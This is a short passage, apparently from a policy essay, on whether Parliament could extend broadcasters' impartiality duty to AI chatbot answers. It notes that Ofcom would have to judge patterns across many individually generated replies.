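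Parliament could extend the broadcasters' duty to AI answers. A regulator would then have to decide which questions count as controversial, as Ofcom already does for television and radio. Ofcom can review a broadcast that everyone heard in the same form, but chatbots write a new answer for each user, so a regulator would have to judge patterns across thousands of answers. A company could then meet the standard on average while many users still got a one-sided reply.
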